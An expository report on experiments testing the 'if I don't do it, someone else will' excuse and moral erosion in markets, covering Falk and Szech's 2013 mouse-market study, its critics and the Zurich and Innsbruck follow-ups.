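# Experiments on the replacement excuse and moral erosion in markets

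## What the replacement excuse claims and how experiments test it

The replacement excuse is the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will". People use it to defend a profitable act that harms someone outside the deal, which economists call a negative externality. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, see signs of the excuse in the opioid, shipping and weapons trades, and suggest that airline passengers use the same reasoning when they assume somebody else would take their seat. Since 2013 economists have run experiments, with real money and real harm, to test whether the excuse changes what people do. The experiments also bear on the older question of whether markets make people readier to harm others, because in a competitive market a rival may close any deal that a conscientious trader turns down. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion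 in markets*, treat this possibility as a key feature of such markets.

British arms exports are the stock example in this literature. In July 2002 the prime minister, Tony Blair, said that if Britain stopped its defence industry from operating, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". In October 2016 the House of Commons debated a motion to suspend British support for the Saudi-led forces in Yemen, pending an inquiry into whether they had broken the laws of war. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, replied that Britain would be "vacating a space that would rapidly be filled by other western countries" (Hansard, *Parliamentary Debates*, 2016).

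Blair's remark makes the factual claim that the arms will reach the buyer whatever Britain does, and implies the moral claim that Britain may therefore sell them. A person's replaceability belief is how likely they think it is that someone else will do the act if they refuse. A person is pivotal when their choice determines whether the harm happens, so someone who is certain to be replaced is not pivotal.

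The second claim follows from the first only with a further premise about what makes an act wrong. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*, a short philosophical essay on Blair's remark, imagines a group of young men who come across an old man alone, one of whom cannot be talked out of robbing him. If another member of the group robs the old man instead, hardly anyone would call that member blameless. The essay also argues that even a moral theory concerned only with consequences must reject the excuse, since on such a theory an act with a bad consequence is wrong, whoever else would have done it. This overstates the case, because most such theories compare an act with what would have happened otherwise, and so do not count a harm that would have happened anyway against the act. The excuse therefore has force for people who judge by consequences, which is why it is worth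 testing.

Johnson went further than Blair. He said that refusing would make matters worse, because the other suppliers would have weaker scruples about humanitarian law and Britain would lose its moderating influence on the conflict. Falk and Szech (2017), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, call this a refined form of the argument and suspect that such refinements are often mere excuses. They suspect this because participants in their experiments did more harm when they were less likely to be pivotal, even though the experiments offered no side benefits. That is good evidence that people don't need the refined argument to do harm, but it has no bearing on whether Johnson was right about the other suppliers.

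### A model of the choice

A small model, meant only as an illustration, keeps the pieces apart. Suppose an experimenter offers a person an amount of money *m* to do something harmful. Let *c* be the cost, in money, that the person feels for a harm they cause, and *r* the chance that someone else will do the deed if they refuse. Let *s* be the cost of breaking a norm or of doing the deed oneself, which replacement does not reduce. The person takes the money if

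*m* > (1 − *r*)*c* + *s*.

The factor (1 − *r*) is the amount by which accepting raises the probability of harm, from *r* if the person refuses to 1 if they accept. The whole right-hand side is the person's reservation price, the smallest payment for which they will accept the harm. Falk and Szech use the same rule without the *s*, so their participants weigh the money against the moral cost multiplied by the chance of being pivotal.

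For example, two people might each face an offer of 10 and a felt cost of 12, one with no *s* and the other with an *s* of 11.

| Chance of being replaced | Reservation price, *s* = 0 | Choice at 10 | Reservation price, *s* = 11 | Choice at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | refuses | 23 | refuses |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | accepts | 13.4 | refuses |
| 1 | 0 | accepts | 11 | refuses |

The person with *s* = 0 judges by consequences alone, as a utilitarian does, so any chance of replacement above one in six brings their price below 10. The person with *s* = 5 needs a more convincing excuse, because the chance of replacement must exceed seven in twelve. The person with *s* = 11 refuses an offer of 10 even when they are certain that refusing changes nothing. They behave like someone who follows a rule ("I don't do that"), an approach that philosophers call deontological and associate with Kant. But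 they would still accept a high enough offer, whereas a strict Kantian would have an *s* that no payment could match.

Experiments have found both kinds of people. Falk and Szech put participants into groups of eight in which one member's consent was enough to kill eight mice. About 18% of those who put their own chance of being pivotal at exactly zero still turned down €10. In another version, people chose one after another whether to take money and destroy a donation to charity. Of the 153 participants who knew that someone before them had already destroyed the donation, eight (5.2%) still refused the money. Falk and Szech conclude that most people reason as utilitarians and few as Kantians, though they allow that some of the refusals may have been mistakes. The model is a reason for more caution about the majority, because taking €10 when the harm is already done shows only that a person's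 *s* is below €10. Someone whose *s* is €8 would take the €10, but might refuse a smaller sum, or refuse €10 when there was still some chance of preventing the harm.

In the table, both reservation prices fall by 9.6 as the chance of replacement rises from 0 to 0.8. An experiment that offers everyone 10 would detect the change in the first person but not in the second. So a finding that the excuse made no difference can mean that it moved nobody, or that the offer was too low to show its effect.

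In Johnson's version, the replacement would do greater harm, with a felt cost of *d* instead of *c*, so the reservation price becomes *c* − *rd* + *s*. With *c* = 12, *d* = 15, *r* = 0.8 and *s* = 0, the price is zero. If the replacement would do even more harm, the price becomes negative, which means a person who judged by consequences would pay to do the deed themselves.

### Making the harm real

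Experimental economists carry out what participants choose, because people who are asked in a survey whether they would harm someone for money face no consequences for their answer. In the simplest of Falk and Szech's charity conditions, a participant either let a €15 donation go to a Bonn charity for children with cancer, or took €10 and destroyed the donation. Falk and Szech made the donation larger than the payment so that it would be harder to justify taking the cash by planning to give it to another good cause. Ziegler and colleagues used cancelled donations to UNICEF for measles vaccines as the harm, and the best-known experiment, from 2013, used the death of a mouse.

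Much of the procedure is meant to convince participants that the stakes are real and to keep concern for reputation from affecting their choices. Falk and Szech told participants that every statement in the instructions was true and that they could check this afterwards. Participants had to answer control questions about who would get what before they could begin. In the mouse experiment, they collected their pay in sealed envelopes, so even the person handing out the envelopes did not know what was inside.

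The experimenter then assigns participants at random to different conditions, for example one in which each person decides alone and one in which others can also trigger the harm. With enough participants, random assignment spreads scrupulous and unscrupulous people about evenly across the conditions, so the experimenter can attribute a difference in behaviour to the condition. In this literature, moral erosion describes behaviour and means a greater readiness to accept third-party harm in one setting than in a comparison setting. A person can become readier to accept harm because their values have weakened (a lower *c* or *s*) or because the new setting makes them more replaceable (a higher *r*), and the experimenter cannot tell which from the difference in behaviour alone.

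To separate them, researchers have to measure or change the replaceability belief. Measuring it is hard because someone who has just taken the money has a motive to believe that everyone else did too. Falk and Szech paid participants €1 or €2 for correctly guessing how many of the seven others in their group had taken it. They also paid 87 outsiders, who had nothing to excuse, to predict the results of the charity experiment. Ziegler and colleagues changed the belief itself by showing traders selected information from earlier sessions.

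Experimenters usually measure the reservation price with a price list. For each of a series of rising payments, the participant chooses between taking the money and preventing the harm. A participant who prevents the harm at €8 but takes the money at €10 has a reservation price between those amounts. Experimenters commonly pick one line at random and carry out the participant's choice on it, which gives participants a reason to answer every line honestly.

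### Measuring a social norm

The *s* in the model partly reflects other people's views, which can be measured. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, define a social norm as a shared perception of how appropriate each possible act is. They described a situation to 199 people and had them rate every available act on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Raters earned an extra $5 or $10 if their rating of one randomly drawn act matched the most common rating in the session. This gave them a reason to guess what most others would say, and a shared norm, if there is one, is the obvious basis for that guess. Asking people for their own opinions would not capture the shared perception, and they might flatter themselves. The scale has no neutral point because raters might have coordinated on it for reasons unrelated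 to norms.

Their main test used the dictator game, in which one person divides money between themselves and a stranger who has no say. In one version, the divider began with $10 and the stranger with nothing. In the other, both began with $5 and the divider could give or take. The same final splits were possible in both. On an appropriateness scale from −1 to 1, ending up with $8 against $2 scored −0.44 when the divider gave $2 and −0.67 when the divider took $3. Ending up with $6 against $4 scored 0.14 for giving and −0.09 for taking. Norms therefore apply to acts as well as outcomes. The replacement excuse concerns only outcomes, so an act can be just as inappropriate when somebody else would have done it, which is why *s* stays outside the bracket that replacement shrinks.

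Krupka and Weber include these ratings in a person's utility, weighted by how much that person cares about them. Across several dictator games, they estimate that people would give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate instead of something inappropriate. The weight determines norm compliance, which is how far people follow the norm they themselves report. Compliance can therefore collapse even if the norm stays the same. When Ziegler and colleagues used the method, 841 of 1,022 participants rated it inappropriate to take €1 for oneself instead of giving €1.50 to UNICEF, but these ratings don't show how many of the same people would take the euro.

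Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, had dividers, recipients and uninvolved third parties rate the same dictator game and found that the ratings did not depend on role. This eases the worry that people who stand to profit will slant their ratings. A more serious limit is that the method measures what people think the common view is, so it misses private rules, which also belong in *s*. For example, a vegetarian may refuse to harm a mouse even when everyone present, including the vegetarian, correctly guesses that most others see little wrong with it.

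### Trading, repetition, replaceability and prizes

Markets combine several features that might each make people more willing to do harm. One is trading, in which a buyer and a seller agree on a price and exchange something, so both take part in the harm. A person choosing alone between cash and a donation is not trading. Another is repetition, because facing the same choice repeatedly may weaken people's moral reluctance whether or not there is a market. Laboratory markets usually run for many rounds, and Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir attribute the erosion seen in the 2013 experiment to repeated play rather than the market.

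People can be replaceable without any trading, as in Falk and Szech's groups of eight, and trading can occur with little replaceability. Ziegler and colleagues point out that when each trader may exchange only one unit, at least one member of every trading pair is pivotal, meaning that total trade falls if that person walks away. When each trader can serve the whole market alone, this is no longer guaranteed, and an additional effect arises that they call market selection. The least scrupulous traders make the last, least profitable trades and so determine the total harm. This can happen even if no one uses the excuse and no one's values change.

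In a tournament, a person cheats or harms others to beat a rival, and would lose by behaving well. In the model, this raises *m*, the gain from doing the deed, but doesn't change *r*. A contestant who cheats can say "I would have lost otherwise", but this excuse is about what would have happened to the contestant, while the replacement excuse is about what would have happened to the victim.

The theory of replaceable traders predates the experiments, and Ziegler and colleagues credit it to a 2007 paper by the economist Joel Sobel on whether markets make people selfish. Sobel models buyers and sellers whose simultaneous bids set a single price and who may care about fairness or each other's gains. If each would rather make a profitable trade than see someone else make it at the same price, the market outcome is the same as if all of them were purely selfish. Trade that looks selfish therefore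 doesn't prove that the traders are selfish or that the market has corrupted them. In the model's terms, they may all have an *r* close to 1 and an *s* below the profit.

Experiments measure different outcomes, such as dead mice or cancelled vaccines, so comparing them requires a common unit. Researchers usually use Cohen's *d*, an effect size that divides the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation. If people demand €12 on average in one setting and €9 in another, and individual prices have a standard deviation of €10, then *d* is 0.3. Even in a common unit, two sensible experiments on the same question can have different true effects because the harm, the stakes or the wording differ. A single experiment cannot measure this variation, called design heterogeneity, however many people take part.

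## The 2013 mouse-market experiment

Laboratory research on moral erosion in markets begins with Falk and Szech's *Morals and markets* (2013), published in *Science*. The two economists had people in Bonn choose between money and the life of a mouse. Some participants chose alone, some bargained with a partner, and some traded in a market of sixteen people. The traders were much more willing to let a mouse die for €10 or less than those who chose alone, and Falk and Szech concluded that "markets erode moral values". According to Breyer and Weimann, who criticise the experiment in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (2014), it took place in May 2012 with 787 participants.

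### The mice and the instructions

The animals were "surplus" mice, which laboratories outside Germany had bred for research and no longer needed. They were healthy, but laboratories commonly gas such mice because keeping them costs money. When a participant chose to save a mouse, the experimenters bought it and had it housed with a few others and given good feed and nesting material. This saved "many hundreds" of mice, according to the University of Bonn's press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013).

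Participants learned none of this background until the experiment was over. The instructions, which Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013) quotes in translation, told them that the life of a healthy young mouse was "entrusted to your care", that it could expect to live about two years, and that gas would flow slowly into a sealed cage until the mouse stopped breathing. A 30-second video showed the killing. Falk, Neuber and Szech, in their later study of groups of eight, describe it as showing four mice that first move about actively, then slow down as the gas comes in, and die with their hearts beating visibly.

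Because the disclosure came late, participants who took the money thought they were having a mouse killed that would otherwise live, when in fact they were declining to rescue one already due to die. Each participant was pivotal under either description, since refusing the money kept the mouse alive. But people often judge a harmful act more harshly than a failure to prevent the same harm, and Falk, Neuber and Szech accept that a different description might have affected how people responded to a change of setting.

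The choice to let a mouse die for money does seem to engage moral attitudes, though some readers doubted this because people set traps for mice in their kitchens. *Homo Moralis* (Deckers, Falk and colleagues, 2021) compared the 2013 participants' choices with their questionnaire answers. Vegetarians and religious people were less likely to accept the death for €10 or less, and men were 13 percentage points more likely than women to accept it. Falk, Neuber and Szech add that people with manipulative, unemotional personalities were more likely to accept, and that acceptance was unrelated to disposable income or keeping a pet. The traits that Deckers and colleagues examined explain only about 18% of the variation in choices.

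### Choosing alone, bargaining and trading

In the individual condition, 124 people each decided whether one mouse would live or die. The instructions presented this as a choice between two trivia quizzes. With Quiz A, participants earned only the €20 for taking part, and the mouse lived. With Quiz B, they earned another €10, and the mouse died.

The bilateral market had 36 sellers and 36 buyers, who traded in pairs. In each round, the seller began with a mouse, and the pair had three minutes to agree on a price. If they agreed, the mouse was killed, the seller received the price, and the buyer received €20 minus the price. At a price of €12, for example, the seller earned €12 and the buyer €8. If they didn't agree, the mouse lived and neither earned anything from the market. Both could post offers and accept the other's at any time, a format called a continuous double auction, but neither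 had to make an offer. After ten rounds, the experimenters drew one at random and carried out its results.

The multilateral market followed the same rules with seven buyers and nine sellers. At most seven trades were possible in a round, so at least two sellers never traded in that round. Deckers and colleagues count 54 sellers, which makes six markets of this size.

| Condition | People counted | Accepted the death for €10 or less | Price | Possible deaths that occurred |
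|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual choice | 124 | 45.9% | €10, fixed | 45.9% |
| Bilateral market | 36 sellers | 72.2% | almost always €10 | 47.7% |
| Multilateral market | 54 sellers | 75.9% | €5.10 on average | 70% |

### How the market percentages are computed

The 72.2% and 75.9% are shares of sellers only. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) explain the calculation. A seller's reservation price in each round is inferred from the prices they accepted or asked for. Falk and Szech kept the lowest of a seller's ten reservation prices and counted the seller as willing if it was €10 or less. In the bilateral market, 26 of the 36 sellers met this test.

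A seller who held out for nine rounds and sold once at €10 therefore counts as willing. Someone choosing alone had only one chance to give in, and this difference later became central to a dispute over whether trading or repetition caused the result. The method can also understate willingness, because a seller who sold only at €12 counts as unwilling even if they would have taken €8 from a buyer who bargained harder.

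The share of mice that died, however, was hardly higher in the bilateral market than in the individual condition. A death in that market required the buyer's consent as well as the seller's, and nobody gets ten chances to qualify under this measure. In the multilateral market, an average of 4.9 of the seven possible trades went through, a significantly higher share of deaths than among people choosing alone. Breyer and Weimann prefer to count deaths. In *Institutions and morals*, Falk and Szech (2015) defend their own measure, arguing that deaths depend on incidental details such as how many partners a trader can approach. Both measures show more harm in the multilateral market, so the choice between them matters mainly for the bilateral one.

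### The control conditions

The bilateral market differed from the individual condition in other ways besides trade. People choosing alone were offered a fixed sum, their decision was certain to take effect, and nobody else gained or lost by it. Falk and Szech added control conditions to address some of these differences.

In the price-list condition, 96 people considered twenty payments, from €2.50 to €50 in steps of €2.50. This condition addresses the suspicion that people choosing alone treated €10 as the going price for a mouse, because the list does not single out one price. It also addresses the worry that traders took their decisions lightly because each round had only a one-in-ten chance of counting. Each line of the list had a one-in-twenty chance, so carelessness should have raised acceptance there even more, but it did not. Deckers and colleagues give acceptance rates of 43% and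 46% for the two individual conditions, and Falk and Szech report that all their results hold if they compare the markets with the price list alone. But participants did not face the list ten times in a row, so this condition cannot rule out an effect of repetition.

Another control, called Two participants, addressed the involvement of two people in a sale. A mouse's death brought €10 to someone choosing alone but €20 to a trading pair, and a seller who refused also deprived the buyer of money. People might therefore agree to a sale out of consideration for their partner. Bartling and colleagues accept that each of the two controls addresses part of the problem, but point out that neither holds the total sum, the number of people and the range of choices all constant at once.

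Falk and Szech also replaced the mouse with a coupon for a local shop, which has no moral significance. According to *Markets Make Us Less Moral* (Draxler, 2013), sellers in the market gave up their coupons about as often as people who decided alone. This is the most informative of the controls because it counts against any explanation in which markets make people more willing to sell things in general, for example by making them keen to close deals. In terms of the earlier model, it suggests that the market changed something on the moral side of the inequality (the felt cost of the harm *c*, the norm cost *s* or the chance of replacement *r*) and did not just make money more attractive.

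### The fall in prices

In the multilateral market, the price of a mouse fell over the ten rounds. The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013) reports an average of €5.10, about half the usual price in the bilateral market. Falk and Szech saw the decline as a further sign of moral decay. They suggested that traders who see others sell cheaply come to think a low price is acceptable.

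Competition offers a simpler explanation for the falling price in Bonn. With nine sellers and seven buyers, a seller who wants to trade has to undercut the others, whatever they are selling. Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2019), in *Where to look for the morals in markets?*, examined this with 640 students in Innsbruck, who traded in groups of ten and split €21.40 with each deal. In half of the markets, every deal also cancelled a donation of the same amount for measles vaccine. Prices depended mostly on which side of the market was more crowded. Where sellers outnumbered buyers, competition pushed prices down, but they fell less when trading harmed third parties. Where the numbers were equal, the harm did not change prices. The clearest effect of the harm was to reduce the number of trades. The falling price in Bonn is therefore weak evidence that anyone's values changed during the session.

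### Three explanations and one result

Falk and Szech named three mechanisms in *Science* in August 2013, in response to a critical letter by Luetge and Rusch (2013), *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets*. Traders can share the guilt, because every sale takes at least two people. They also learn what passes as normal by seeing others buy and sell. In a market with many traders, they can use the replacement excuse. Early accounts of the article, including Draxler's and Econlib's, mention another possibility, that haggling over money distracts people from the mouse.

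Each of the three would lower a trader's reservation price in a different way. A person with a *c* of 9 and an *s* of 4 has a price of €13, so they refuse €10 when alone. If sharing the guilt halves *c*, the price drops to €8.50. If seeing other people trade removes *s*, it drops to €9. If the person comes to think there is an even chance of being replaced, it drops to €8.50. The experimenter sees the same sale at €10 in all three cases.

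In the bilateral market, a seller who refuses to trade saves the mouse for certain, because the buyer has no other seller to buy from. The replacement excuse is therefore false there, yet 72.2% of the sellers accepted. Something other than replaceability must have raised acceptance above the individual level in that market. Possible causes include shared guilt, seeing a buyer make bids, the distraction of haggling, and repetition.

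Replaceability could have affected decisions only in the multilateral market, where acceptance was 3.7 percentage points higher than in the bilateral market. Because there were so few sellers, a rough 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −15 to +22 points, and it would be wider if it allowed for traders in the same market influencing one another. The excuse may have had no effect or a considerable one. Even a precise estimate would have been hard to interpret, because traders in the larger market could also watch more people trade. They were also not fully replaceable, since each could make only one trade per round.

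Falk and Szech asked participants who had accepted a mouse's death to rate their bad conscience on a seven-point scale, and traders in the bilateral market gave lower ratings than people who had chosen alone. The excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" cannot be true in a market with one buyer and one seller, although Lifehacker Australia, which quotes this result, remarks that it seems to apply. Shared guilt and a weaker norm would explain the lower ratings equally well, and people who have just taken the money also have a reason to play down their guilt.

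Falk and Szech did not claim to have separated the mechanisms. In their 2015 reply, they compare the experiment to a race between a car and a bicycle, which shows the faster vehicle even though the two differ in many ways. This comparison is a fair defence of the claim that this market as a whole led to more acceptance than this individual choice. It gives less support to a general claim about markets, because other markets share only some of these features. With Neuber, they studied replaceability separately in the groups of eight.

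### Reception

The article drew wide attention, especially in Germany, where several daily newspapers covered it and television programmes invited Falk and Szech to debate with moral philosophers. The Huffington Post's headline was "Markets Erode Morals, Let People Do Horrible Things: Study". Breyer and Weimann attributed the interest to the distrust of markets that followed the financial crisis. The university's press release had linked the experiment to child labour, exploited workers and cruelty in meat production, and The Local opened its report by mentioning cut-price T-shirts. However, shoppers rarely see a video of the harm before paying, and they are far more replaceable than a seller in the experiment's bilateral market.

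Ulrich Thielemann, an economic ethicist, told the German press that the result was important but "very bad", and called for legally binding social and environmental standards because individual shoppers can achieve so little. Luetge and Rusch objected that the effects of real markets depend mostly on the rules that govern them, and that the experiment could not show which alternative to markets would do less harm. Falk and Szech replied that they did not oppose market economies as such and had studied only how trade affects outsiders.

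Other critics objected to the word "erode". Econlib's commentator argued that it presents people outside markets as moral until competition wears them down. The commentator added that scientists who kill mice also share their guilt with colleagues, without any market. Holly Doremus, a professor of environmental law at Berkeley, agreed in Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) that the experiment showed bargaining can weaken the check of moral intuition on a single decision. But she wrote that erosion implies lasting damage, and that Falk and Szech had no evidence that anyone's moral standards were lower after the experiment than before it.

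## The dispute over whether trading or repetition caused the result

Breyer and Weimann wrote their comment on the mouse experiment in August 2013, within months of its publication. They accepted the data but argued that it supported the opposite conclusion. They concentrated on the bilateral market, where a seller and a buyer had ten rounds to agree on a mouse's death. They noted several differences between this market and the condition in which people chose alone, including that people choosing alone had faced the decision only once. Bartling and colleagues later designed an experiment around this difference in repetition.

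### Which condition was the market?

Breyer and Weimann argue that in a typical market decision the customer takes the price as given, as when a supermarket shopper chooses between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate without haggling. On their view, the person who chose alone between €10 and a mouse was in the same position, since they could buy the mouse's life at a fixed price of €10. The bargaining pairs were more like unions and employers negotiating over wages, where each side hides how little it would accept. The pairs also knew that they had exactly €20 to divide, whereas a buyer and a seller in a real market seldom know how much they stand to gain between them. If the people choosing alone were the ones in a market, then the results, 45.9% for them and 72.2% for the bargaining pairs, would mean that people behave more morally in markets than outside them.

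Falk and Szech replied that the double auction is a standard tool for studying markets and reliably produces the textbook competitive outcome, even with very few traders. They also pointed out that the supermarket's price for chocolate comes from many firms and customers dealing with one another, so it gives the shopper some information about what other people do, whereas the €10 in the individual condition did not. They added that the price list gave similar results without singling out €10.

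Data cannot settle which condition should be called a "market", but Falk and Szech's reply narrows their original claim. They use "market" to mean a setting in which people receive social information about whether a trade is legitimate and may focus on profit. A shop with posted prices could fit that description without any bargaining, but the Bonn experiment did not include one. When Breyer and Weimann published their comment in 2015, they gave it a new subtitle urging care in drawing policy conclusions from experiments, which is sound advice whichever side is right about the label.

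### How many mice should have died?

Breyer and Weimann compare the conditions by the share of mice that died, which was 45.9% when people chose alone and 47.7% in the bilateral market. Falk and Szech answer that these figures are not comparable, because a sale required two people to agree. If traders had been as scrupulous as people choosing alone, 45.9% would have accepted €10, and both members of a random pair would have accepted in 0.459 × 0.459 = 21.1% of cases. The actual share of mice that died in the bilateral market was more than twice that benchmark.

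The benchmark assumes that the pair splits the €20 evenly. Breyer and Weimann object that a trader who would settle for less than €10 can make a deal with one who wants more, so the benchmark should count every pair whose reservation prices add up to €20 or less. The size of this correction depends on how reservation prices are distributed. Suppose, for illustration, that 23% of people would accept the death for €5, another 23% for €10 and 27% for €15, while the other 27% would refuse even €20.

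| Pair | Chance of meeting |
|---|---|
| Both would accept €10 or less | 0.46 × 0.46 = 21.2% |
| One wants €5, the other €15 | 2 × 0.23 × 0.27 = 12.4% |
| All pairs that can agree | 33.6% |

In the extreme case, everyone who accepts €10 would also accept almost nothing, and everyone else would accept just under €20. Then only pairs of two people from the more demanding group would fail to agree, and 1 − 0.541² = 70.7% of the mice could die without anyone's scruples changing. So the benchmark could be as low as 21.1% or as high as 70.7%, and the observed 47.7% falls well inside that range.

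The prices in Bonn support Falk and Szech, however. They report that pairs almost always agreed on €10, so very few deaths can have come from someone who would accept €5 trading with someone who wanted €15. If pairs formed at random and split the money evenly, a death rate of 47.7% implies that about 69% of traders accepted €10 in a typical round, since both had to accept and 0.69 × 0.69 is about 0.48. The traders therefore seem to have been more willing to accept €10 than the people who chose alone, and not just because of the rule that counted a seller's lowest price in ten rounds. But the calculation doesn't show what caused the difference.

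### Several changes at once

Breyer and Weimann list three features that changed between the individual condition and the markets: how the price was set, how many people decided, and whether a decision was certain to take effect. They also object that nobody asked participants beforehand whether they thought killing mice was wrong or whether they owned a cat that regularly killed mice. Falk and Szech reply that such questions could distort the experiment, because people like to act consistently with what they have just said. They are right, and random assignment makes the questions largely unnecessary, since people with strong views about mice should end up in every condition.

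The reply to the list of changes compared the experiment to a race between a car and a bicycle. This comparison works as long as every difference is part of the vehicles themselves. Repetition is not an inherent part of markets, because people can sell something once and can choose alone many times. The experiment was therefore like a race in which the car had ten attempts, the bicycle had one, and only the best time counted.

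### The replication in Zurich

Bartling and colleagues gave participants the same number of attempts in the trading and non-trading conditions. Of their 666 participants, all students in Zurich, 604 took part in the main experiment, where they could earn up to 20 Swiss francs by giving up a donation of 60 francs. The donation would have paid for an operation in India to correct disfigurement caused by leprosy, for a patient who could not otherwise have had one. The researchers deliberately chose a harm that did not involve mice, reasoning that a general effect of markets on morals should also appear with other harms.

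To check that the choice was a moral one, they had the remaining 62 participants rate it with Krupka and Weber's method. All but one expected most people to call taking the 20 francs inappropriate, and "very inappropriate" was the most common answer. The experiment financed 181 operations.

In the market conditions, two participants had three minutes to agree on how to split 20 francs. Each could post demands and accept the other's offer, and if they agreed, the patient lost the operation. In the non-market conditions, one participant decided alone about each of the 21 ways to split 20 francs in whole numbers with a passive partner. The computer then drew one split and carried out the participant's decision about it. Both settings therefore had two people, 20 francs and 21 possible splits, which was not the case in Bonn.

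They also removed a difference in timing. Participants in the Bonn markets had played a practice round between watching the video of the gassing and making their first decision, so the video's emotional effect had time to fade. The Zurich traders practised before they learned about the leprosy patients.

Half of the conditions lasted one round and the other half lasted ten, with a new partner each round and one round drawn at the end to count. The table gives the share of participants with a reservation price of 10 francs or less. For the ten-round conditions, it gives the share based on each person's lowest price, which Falk and Szech used, and the share based on each person's median price.

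| | One round | Ten rounds, lowest price | Ten rounds, median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-market | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

Comparing one non-market round with ten market rounds, as the Bonn experiment did, gives 41.2% against 74.5%. These figures are very close to the original result, despite the different city, currency and victim. But when the number of rounds is the same, the market makes almost no difference. The gap of five percentage points between the ten-round conditions could easily be due to chance, and it disappears when median prices are used.

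As in Bonn, traders who would have settled for 10 francs or less count as unwilling if they made a deal for more. Bartling and colleagues therefore also counted everyone who accepted any amount up to 20 francs. In one round, 61.8% did so outside the market and 56.1% in it. In ten rounds, judged by lowest prices, 78.6% did so outside the market and 84.9% in it. Neither difference is statistically significant, nor is the difference in any of the ten rounds taken separately. This check still counts willing traders as refusers if they waited in vain for an offer and never posted a demand, which would make the market look slightly more moral than it was.

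The samples were larger than in Bonn's bilateral market but still modest. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the market runs from −13 to +14 percentage points in the one-round conditions and from −7 to +17 in the ten-round conditions. Both intervals exclude the original difference of 26 points but include an effect of 10 points.

### Why ten rounds raise the figure

Part of the increase comes from the counting rule, because anyone who accepts a low price even once in ten rounds counts as willing. Imagine a group in which 40% always accept 10 francs, 25% never do, and 35% have a 10% chance of accepting in each round. In any single round, 43.5% of the group would accept on average. Over ten rounds, each person in the 35% has a 65% chance of accepting at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so about 63% of the group would count as willing even though nobody's standards had changed.

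Bartling and colleagues found that many participants changed their reservation price between rounds in the ten-round non-market condition, where the researchers could observe these prices directly. They call a participant stable if the person gave the same price in all ten rounds, and 41 of the 98 did. Of these, 41.5% would accept 10 francs or less, almost exactly the share among people who chose only once. Of the 57 unstable participants, 89.5% would accept 10 francs or less based on their lowest price, but only 42.1% based on their highest. Nearly half of the unstable participants (27 of 57) therefore asked for more than 10 francs in at least one round and would have accepted 10 or less in another.

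The counting rule can't be the whole explanation, because the median is not sensitive to one bad round and still gives 57.1%, against 41.2% for people who chose once. The highest prices also support this conclusion. If repetition had only made people waver around their usual standard, judging each of them by their most scrupulous round should have put the share of willing people below 41.2%, but it was 41.8% for stable and unstable participants together. Using the median removes about 12 of the 28 points by which ten rounds raised the non-market figure. The other 16 suggest that people were readier to take the money in a typical round, though that estimate is less certain, with a rough confidence interval from 2 to 30 points.

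Moral licensing, in which people who have behaved well feel entitled to behave badly, could produce this pattern. A participant who has saved a patient's operation in round three may feel free to take the money in round four. The reverse, moral cleansing, occurs when someone behaves well to make up for an earlier lapse. Bartling and colleagues add that people may take the money early because they expect a chance to be good later. In the model from the start of this report, having behaved well would temporarily lower *s*, the cost of breaking a norm.

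They offer this only as a possible interpretation, and they say that they did not design the experiment to find out how repetition works. They also classified participants as stable or unstable by how they behaved during the ten rounds, and people with firm views in either direction were always the most likely to be stable. The match between 41.5% and 41.2% therefore does not prove that repetition left the stable participants unaffected.

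The share of Zurich participants willing to accept 10 francs stayed about level from the first round to the last, both in the market and outside it, so the results don't show the gradual wearing down that "erosion" suggests. Since that share was typically higher than among people who chose once, participants in the ten-round conditions must have been more willing to take the money from early on. Habit cannot explain this, because they had not yet had time to form one, but the expectation of further chances could.

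The payment rule that Breyer and Weimann had complained about could also have caused the result. A participant who knows that a round has only a one-in-ten chance of counting may take it less seriously. In Zurich, the effect of this rule cannot be separated from that of repetition, because the two always occurred together. But there is some evidence against this explanation, since there was no sign of such carelessness in the Bonn price list. In the one-round Zurich conditions, a non-market decision had a one-in-21 chance of counting and a market deal was certain to count, yet the two shares were practically identical. An experimenter could test the explanation properly by making all ten rounds count.

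### Falling prices and missing trades

Falk and Szech's second sign of moral decay was the falling price of a mouse in their larger market. The Innsbruck experiment by Sutter and colleagues showed that competition between sellers can explain this fall. Sutter and colleagues ran their markets for ten rounds with five sellers and five buyers, six sellers and four buyers, or four sellers and six buyers. They ran each combination both with and without the cancelled vaccine donation.

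They begin with a simple model of how scruples should affect a market. Traders differ in how much they dislike causing the harm. This dislike raises the lowest price a seller will accept and lowers the highest price a buyer will pay, so the most reluctant people on both sides drop out and the number of trades falls. If buyers and sellers are equally numerous and equally scrupulous, the two shifts cancel out and the price stays at half of the total. Moral concern should therefore be detectable in the number of trades, but it may not be detectable in the price.

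The results largely fit. With five traders on each side, trading fell from 98% of the possible deals to 67% when trades cancelled donations, and the average price hardly changed. With six sellers and four buyers, the price fell by about 50 cents a round when trading harmed nobody, and by about 24 cents a round when it cancelled donations. With four sellers and six buyers, the price rose in both cases. If falling prices showed moral decay, these rising prices would have to show moral improvement, even though the traders were cancelling the same donations.

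Sutter and colleagues also argue that the number of trades should have risen as prices fell, even if nobody's standards changed, and more steeply if standards were slipping. Buyers were the scarcer side in the markets with six sellers, and falling prices gave reluctant buyers a growing incentive to overcome their scruples. But the number of trades did not rise and, if anything, declined slightly. Like the shares in Zurich, which stayed level, this is hard to reconcile with a moral decline from one round to the next.

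For traders on the crowded side of the Innsbruck markets, "someone else will do it" was close to correct. In the markets with unequal numbers, each person on the scarcer side who refused to trade reduced the number of deals in a round by about 1.1. On the crowded side, another trader usually stepped in, so each refuser reduced the number by only 0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Those refusers did move the price closer to an even split.

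### What the replication leaves open

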